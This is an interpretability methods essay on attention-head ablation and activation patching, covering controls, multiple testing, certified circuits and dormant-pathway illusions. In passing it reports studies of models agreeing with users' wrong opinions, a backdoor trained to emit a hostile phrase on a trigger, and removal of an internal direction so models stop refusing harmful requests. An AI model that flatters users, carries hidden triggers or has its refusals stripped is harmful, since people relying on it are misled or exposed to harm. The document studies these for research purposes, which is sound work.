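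A description of a flip caused by patching should name both prompts. On BBQ, copying L17H24's output from the scenario with the extra evidence into the run without it changed Llama-3's answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs. The copied output is therefore enough to change many answers when the rest of the model is working, but this doesn't show that the head alone decides them or that no other head could have done the same. A patch can also work through a pathway that the intact model doesn't use, so it is safer to write that the head's output "can change" the answer than that it "normally determines" it.

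"Depended" is the natural word for describing the effect of removing a head. For up to 44% of the selected questions, Llama's agreement with the wrong opinion depended on a single head, meaning the model gave the right answer when that head's output was set to zero. A sentence reporting this figure should mention the selection, because the figure applies only to questions on which the opinion had changed the answer.

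Numbers matter even more when reporting a null result than when reporting a flip. A K=1 experiment almost never justifies the claim "Head A plays no role in sycophancy." A better report would be: "Removing head A from the intact model flipped none of 100 answers and shifted the logit difference by an average of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09." Even with zero flips in 100, the true flip rate could be as high as 3.7%, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval. The interval around the shift shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

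The conclusion should also be limited to what the researcher changed. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of their readers and writers from a base model into its assistant-trained version, and the model followed misleading cues about as often as before. They concluded only that these weights don't account for the difference between the two models, since the copied heads still received their inputs from the other layers of the trained model. Training may have changed those inputs, and a later experiment in the same study suggests that it did. When they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between two successive stages of training, the influence of a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to its level at the other stage.

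## Controls that separate a specific effect from a general disturbance

Changing a head can change a model's answers even if the head has no particular role in the behaviour. The change may disturb the model, as zeroing random heads apparently did in Qwen3-8B. Or the researcher may have tried so many heads that one was bound to look important. A control is a second intervention that resembles the first except in the respect that matters to the claim. If the control has the same effect, the first result doesn't support the claim.

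### Five heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang ran several of these checks on a copying task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Each prompt consists of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct continuation is the fourth word. Huang zeroed one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

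The first problem was that an existing program removed a mixture of heads instead of a single one, the mistake described earlier under zero ablation. Its list of the five most important heads had none in common with the correct procedure's list. Comparing heads with other heads might not expose such a mistake, because removing a mixture of heads can also have a large, repeatable effect. Huang therefore checked that the intervention zeroed only the chosen head's numbers and that switching it off restored the original output exactly.

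The second problem was using accuracy to measure damage. GPT-2 small never got the unrelated task, adding two numbers up to 20, right, so its accuracy there could not fall. On the copying task, it chose the right word on 99.5% of the prompts, and accuracy could fall only if another word overtook the right one. The log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which brings the equivalent probability to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still be the most likely one, so a loss of this size can leave accuracy unchanged.

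Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them again on the other. As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 from the same layers as the selected heads.

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of the control sets |
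|---|---|---|
| the five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the control sets matched the selected heads. The p-value is the share of control sets that do at least as well as the selected heads, with one added to both counts:

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of control sets drawn, and $k$ is the number whose effect matched or exceeded that of the selected heads. With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, $p$ is about 0.001, the smallest value possible with this many draws.

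This result is unsurprising. Huang chose the five heads because their effects were the largest, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five will beat nearly all of the 481 million possible sets of five. The comparison does show that heads differ reliably in how much they matter to the copying task, but a head that the model needs for every task would also pass it.

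The addition task tests that possibility. Huang subtracted the selected heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying, which left 0.139 nats. Removing these heads must have lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The p-value for the difference was 0.078, because about 77 of the 1,000 random sets appeared at least as specific to copying. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The selected heads again beat both kinds of control set, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, whereas a specific effect should become clearer with more prompts.

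The same procedure did find heads with a specific effect in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads. Removing the selected heads reduced performance by 0.586 nats on copying and only about 0.09 on addition, with a p-value of 0.001. The test can therefore detect specificity, so its failure to do so in GPT-2 small is more informative.

However, addition is a weak unrelated task for these models because neither can do it. If a model already assigns a sum a very low probability, a further fall in its log-probability needn't mean that any useful computation was damaged. A task that the model does well would test for general damage better. Huang also used only one unrelated task, one split of the prompts and zero ablation, and a different replacement value might have changed the ranking.

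### The rival explanations

Each control tests a different rival explanation, so a result that survives one may still fail another.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| the same number of random heads | Changing any heads would have this effect. |
| other heads from the same layers | Changing any heads at this depth would have it. |
| heads with equally large outputs | The effect comes from the size of the disturbance. |
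| prompts that played no part in choosing the heads | The heads looked important by luck. |
| an unrelated task | The model needs these heads for everything. |
| a donor prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The patch carried the answer itself. |
| a donor prompt with the same computation as the recipient | The patch carried the general context of another prompt. |
| the recipient's own outputs, patched back in | The patching procedure disturbs the model. |

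Depth could plausibly have explained the effect in Huang's experiment, because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect everything that follows. Control heads from the same layers had a somewhat larger effect than random heads (0.051 against 0.029), but only an eighth of the selected heads' effect. Drawing such a control takes some care because three of the selected heads were in the first layer, and a program that replaced each one independently could have picked the same substitute three times or picked another selected head.

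For sycophancy, the unrelated task should use the same answer words as the main one. For example, a question such as "Is ice warmer than steam?" would reveal a general tendency to say "Yes".

### A donor with the same answer

Activation patching needs its own controls because the donor prompt usually differs from the recipient in more than one way. If copying a head's output from the Canberra run into the Sydney run flips the answer to "Yes", the head may have carried the information that the user's opinion is right, or only the answer "Yes". To distinguish these, a researcher can patch in the head's output from a prompt that the model answers with "Yes" for another reason, such as "Is ice frozen water?". If this patch flips the answer just as often, the first flip is not evidence that the head carries information about the user's opinion.

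Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this and similar controls to heads that had already passed several other tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, but by at most 0.486 nats on the other kinds of question. Information about the task could be read from the leading head's activation, and restoring that head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

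Quirke tested whether the head signals which operation to perform by copying its output from an addition question (the donor) into a subtraction question (the recipient). The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But when the donor used the same operation as the recipient, the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats. The log-probabilities of candidate answers that merely had the right format rose as well. The patch had apparently moved general information about the donor prompt. Without the same-operation donor, the 1.209-nat rise would have looked like good evidence for an "addition head".

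Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight of the fifteen combinations of three models and five kinds of question, and found no head whose output cleanly transferred an operation. A negative result like this needs evidence that the method could have succeeded. The same approach recovered function vectors, internal states already known to make a model perform a particular task, when Quirke added them to prompts that left the task open. The evidence was weaker for prompts that already specified an operation, as in the main experiment. Quirke trained three tiny models to add or subtract, and the method recovered a state that could override the prompt in only one of them.

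A head can be important even if its effect doesn't transfer to other contexts. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found strongly influenced the answer in their original context but had little effect outside it. Quirke's controls matter for the narrower claim that a head carries a particular instruction or piece of information.

### Picking the best of 1,600 heads

A researcher who tests every head and reports the best one will overstate its effect. Suppose that none of Phi-4's 1,600 heads has any influence on agreement, and that a researcher tests each of them at the 5% level. The expected number of heads that pass by chance is

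$$1{,}600 \times 0.05 = 80$$

If 1,600 heads have no real effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that none passes is $0.95^{1600}$, which is practically zero. The size of the largest effect is also misleading. If each measured shift in the logit difference has a standard error of 0.1, the largest of the 1,600 shifts will average about 0.34 by chance alone, but the same head's expected shift on fresh prompts is zero.

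One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.003% for each head. To pass, a head's shift must then be about 4 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.6. Control sets must also be larger. With 1,000 draws the p-value can't fall below 0.001, so reaching the new threshold takes about 32,000 draws.

Researchers can avoid this problem by ranking the heads on one set of prompts, choosing one, and testing only that head on another set. With one test instead of 1,600, a head with no real effect has a 5% chance of passing, and the selection doesn't bias the second estimate. The drawback is that half the prompts don't contribute to the final estimate.

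Some effects are too large to be explained by picking the best of many heads. Sun and colleagues patched each of the roughly one thousand heads in Llama-3 8B, and patching the best one raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points across 277 cases. Even if the changes had varied as much as possible between cases, the standard error would have been only about 6 points, and the best of a thousand heads with no real effect would be expected to show a rise of about 20 points by chance.

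Pandey ranked Phi-4's 1,600 heads by write norm rather than by how many answers they flipped, so the single head reported was also not picked for having the best result. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 41% agreement, but a comparison with other single heads is still missing.

The number of heads, K, can also be found by searching. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, fixed both the ranking and the sizes to be tested before looking at the final prompts. They trained models to output a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a trigger, then looked for the circuit responsible. They searched among features of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds everything the training added, rather than among attention heads. They ranked the features on one set of prompts. On another,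 they tested the top K features, increasing K until removing those features stopped the behaviour on every prompt, and keeping only those features preserved it.

Removing the resulting circuits stopped the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new prompts containing the trigger. Masiak and colleagues also applied the procedure to ordinary adapters, whose features are not sparse. The circuits found there contained at least half of the adapter and were no more specific than random sets of the same size. Only the comparison with random sets showed that a circuit can be large enough to pass tests of sufficiency and necessity even when the choice of components matters little.

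### Certifying that some set of heads works

Hypothesis tests can put error bars on the score of a circuit that someone has already proposed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Shi and colleagues (2024) for this approach and extends the guarantee to cases where the researcher is still searching for the circuit. A typical claim is that patching some set of at most three heads together flips more than 90% of the answers.

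He and colleagues first studied six models for which they could calculate the true flip rates. These were GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random training seed. They used the Mary-and-John sentences, with a donor sentence that repeated the other name and so had the other answer. In each model, they patched all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads at the last token, on 2,048 sentence pairs.

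They then imitated the usual practice of testing every candidate set on the same sample of prompts and accepting the claim if any set exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The cause is again selection, since each model had between 106 and 470 candidate sets and only one had to exceed the threshold by chance.

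Their alternative, which they call a witness certificate, keeps a running measure of evidence $E_j$ for each candidate set $j$. It grows when the patches succeed more often than a flip rate at the threshold would predict. The researcher accepts the claim as soon as

$$\sum_j \omega_j E_j \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \omega_j \le 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the weights $\omega_j$ express which sets looked most promising beforehand. For an error rate of 5%, the weighted evidence has to reach 20. If no set really exceeds the threshold, the expected value of each $E_j$ is never more than 1. Neither, then, is that of the weighted sum, and the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The researcher can therefore check the total after every patch and stop as soon as it is high enough. Any search method can propose the candidates,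 provided that only patches made after a set's proposal count as evidence for it.

How many patches this takes depends on how far the best set's flip rate $\mu$ is from the threshold $\tau$. If the researcher already knew which set to test, a certificate would need on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu \ln\dfrac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\dfrac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, two heads flipped 97.4% of the answers to questions about capital cities. With a threshold of 90%, the formula gives about 71 patches, and the actual certificate took 132. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads flipped 90.5% of the answers, for which the formula gives about 19,000 patches, and certificates typically took about 94,000. Close to the threshold, halving the distance between the flip rate and the threshold quadruples the number of patches, so establishing that a circuit just passes 90% takes a very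 large number of patches, and 100 prompts are far too few.

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before starting, they wrote down each claim and the resources they expected it to require. They certified 220 of 223 claims. The other three had a 98% threshold, and their sets succeeded about 98.0% to 98.1% of the time. Each certificate has its own 5% error rate, so in the worst case about 11 of the 220 could be false. But every certified set exceeded its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

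A 90% threshold can single out one smallest set of heads, at least on this task. In each of the five retrained models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed. In GPT-2 small, the best pair flipped only 46.6% of the answers, and only one set of three from the 14 candidate heads passed. Larger sets also pass, and the best set of four in GPT-2 small flipped 98.2% of the answers, so the threshold identifies a single circuit only if the researcher also looks for the smallest set. The size of that set depends on the model. The retrained models needed two heads and GPT-2 small needed three, although all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

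On these sentences, no single head flipped more than 7.3% of the answers in GPT-2 small or more than 48% in any of the other five models. On the questions about capitals, however, He and colleagues certified that one head in Qwen2.5-1.5B flips more than half of the answers.

They also certified the opposite claim, that no single head reaches the threshold. This requires evidence against every head in the model, but most heads fail almost immediately, so it took only 672 to 2,560 patches at the 90% threshold. Ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000. For a K=1 claim, then, comparing the chosen head with all the others takes little more computation than comparing it with a random sample, and it removes any doubt about whether the sample was typical.

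A certificate guarantees only the claim as the researcher worded it. He and colleagues also certified that removing a certain direction from a model's internal state makes it answer more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing. This result is striking for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refuses 90.6% of them when intact. They certified the same claim for the smallest SmolLM2 model, but that model refuses only 6.1% without any intervention, so the claim would be true even if they had removed nothing. They acknowledge that the result for this model means little, and it shows why even a formally proven rate needs to be compared with the intact model's rate.

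Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about a different question, whether a component would still be in the circuit if the prompts had been slightly different. They repeatedly delete a random part of the prompt set and run the search again. A component stays in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and its place is then secure against any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

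$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

and $p$ is the probability of deleting each prompt. If each run deletes 90% of the prompts on average and $\tau$ is 0.95, the guarantee covers up to five changes. In GPT-2 small, circuits built this way had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. The procedure removes components that owe their place to a few unusual prompts. It doesn't exclude heads that the model needs for every task, since a search would select those every time.

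### Flips through a dormant pathway

A flip can pass every control described so far and still not show how the model normally produces its answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when a researcher patches only one direction of a component's output.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and calculates the output as twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

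Suppose the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches the direction that combines the first two values in equal parts. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The patch leaves the third value, which normally determines the output, unchanged. It uses the difference between the two runs in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

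Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. They trained a procedure to find directions that control which name the model prefers, both in an MLP that contributes little to the task and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100% brings the difference to zero, and a negative figure means the patch strengthened the right answer.

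| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| one direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| one direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

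Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the entire MLP had no such effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. If the direction had carried the information by itself, leaving out a part that can't affect the output should have made little difference, as was the case in the residual stream. Looking only at the shift would have been more misleading than counting flips. Makelov and colleagues still prefer the shift as a measure, because three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together change the answer.

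Hase and colleagues found that small changes to a layer's weights can rewrite a fact even if the model doesn't seem to store the fact in that layer. Patching one direction can activate a dormant pathway, and Makelov and colleagues showed that this patching is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so they think the edit may work the same way. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model stores the fact.

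In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. Intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions, they say, so the proposed check may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

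The objection has some force. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden values makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the number. They argue that the same defense fails for the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, since a similar rotation there would have to mix the outputs of different components. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one. They think this unlikely because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a direction like the one in GPT-2 small.

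Comparing the patch with one that replaces the whole component is a useful check, but it can't show on its own whether the effect is genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. The size of the change to the state is no more reliable as a test, because a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while changing the state by no more than the natural difference between the two runs.

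Patching a whole head is safer than patching one direction within it, because the patched output is one the head really produces on another prompt. But a similar problem can arise between heads. Suppose head A contributes −1.5 to the logit difference on the Sydney prompt and +1.5 on the Canberra prompt, while head B does the reverse, so that their contributions sum to zero on both prompts. Patching only A's Canberra output into the Sydney run raises the logit difference by 3.0 and may well flip the answer, although the two heads together have nothing to do with why the model answers the two prompts differently. Patching both heads, or the whole layer if they share one, would reveal the cancellation. Patching random heads as a control would not reveal it, because most heads have no partner that cancels them, and A would still look exceptional by comparison.
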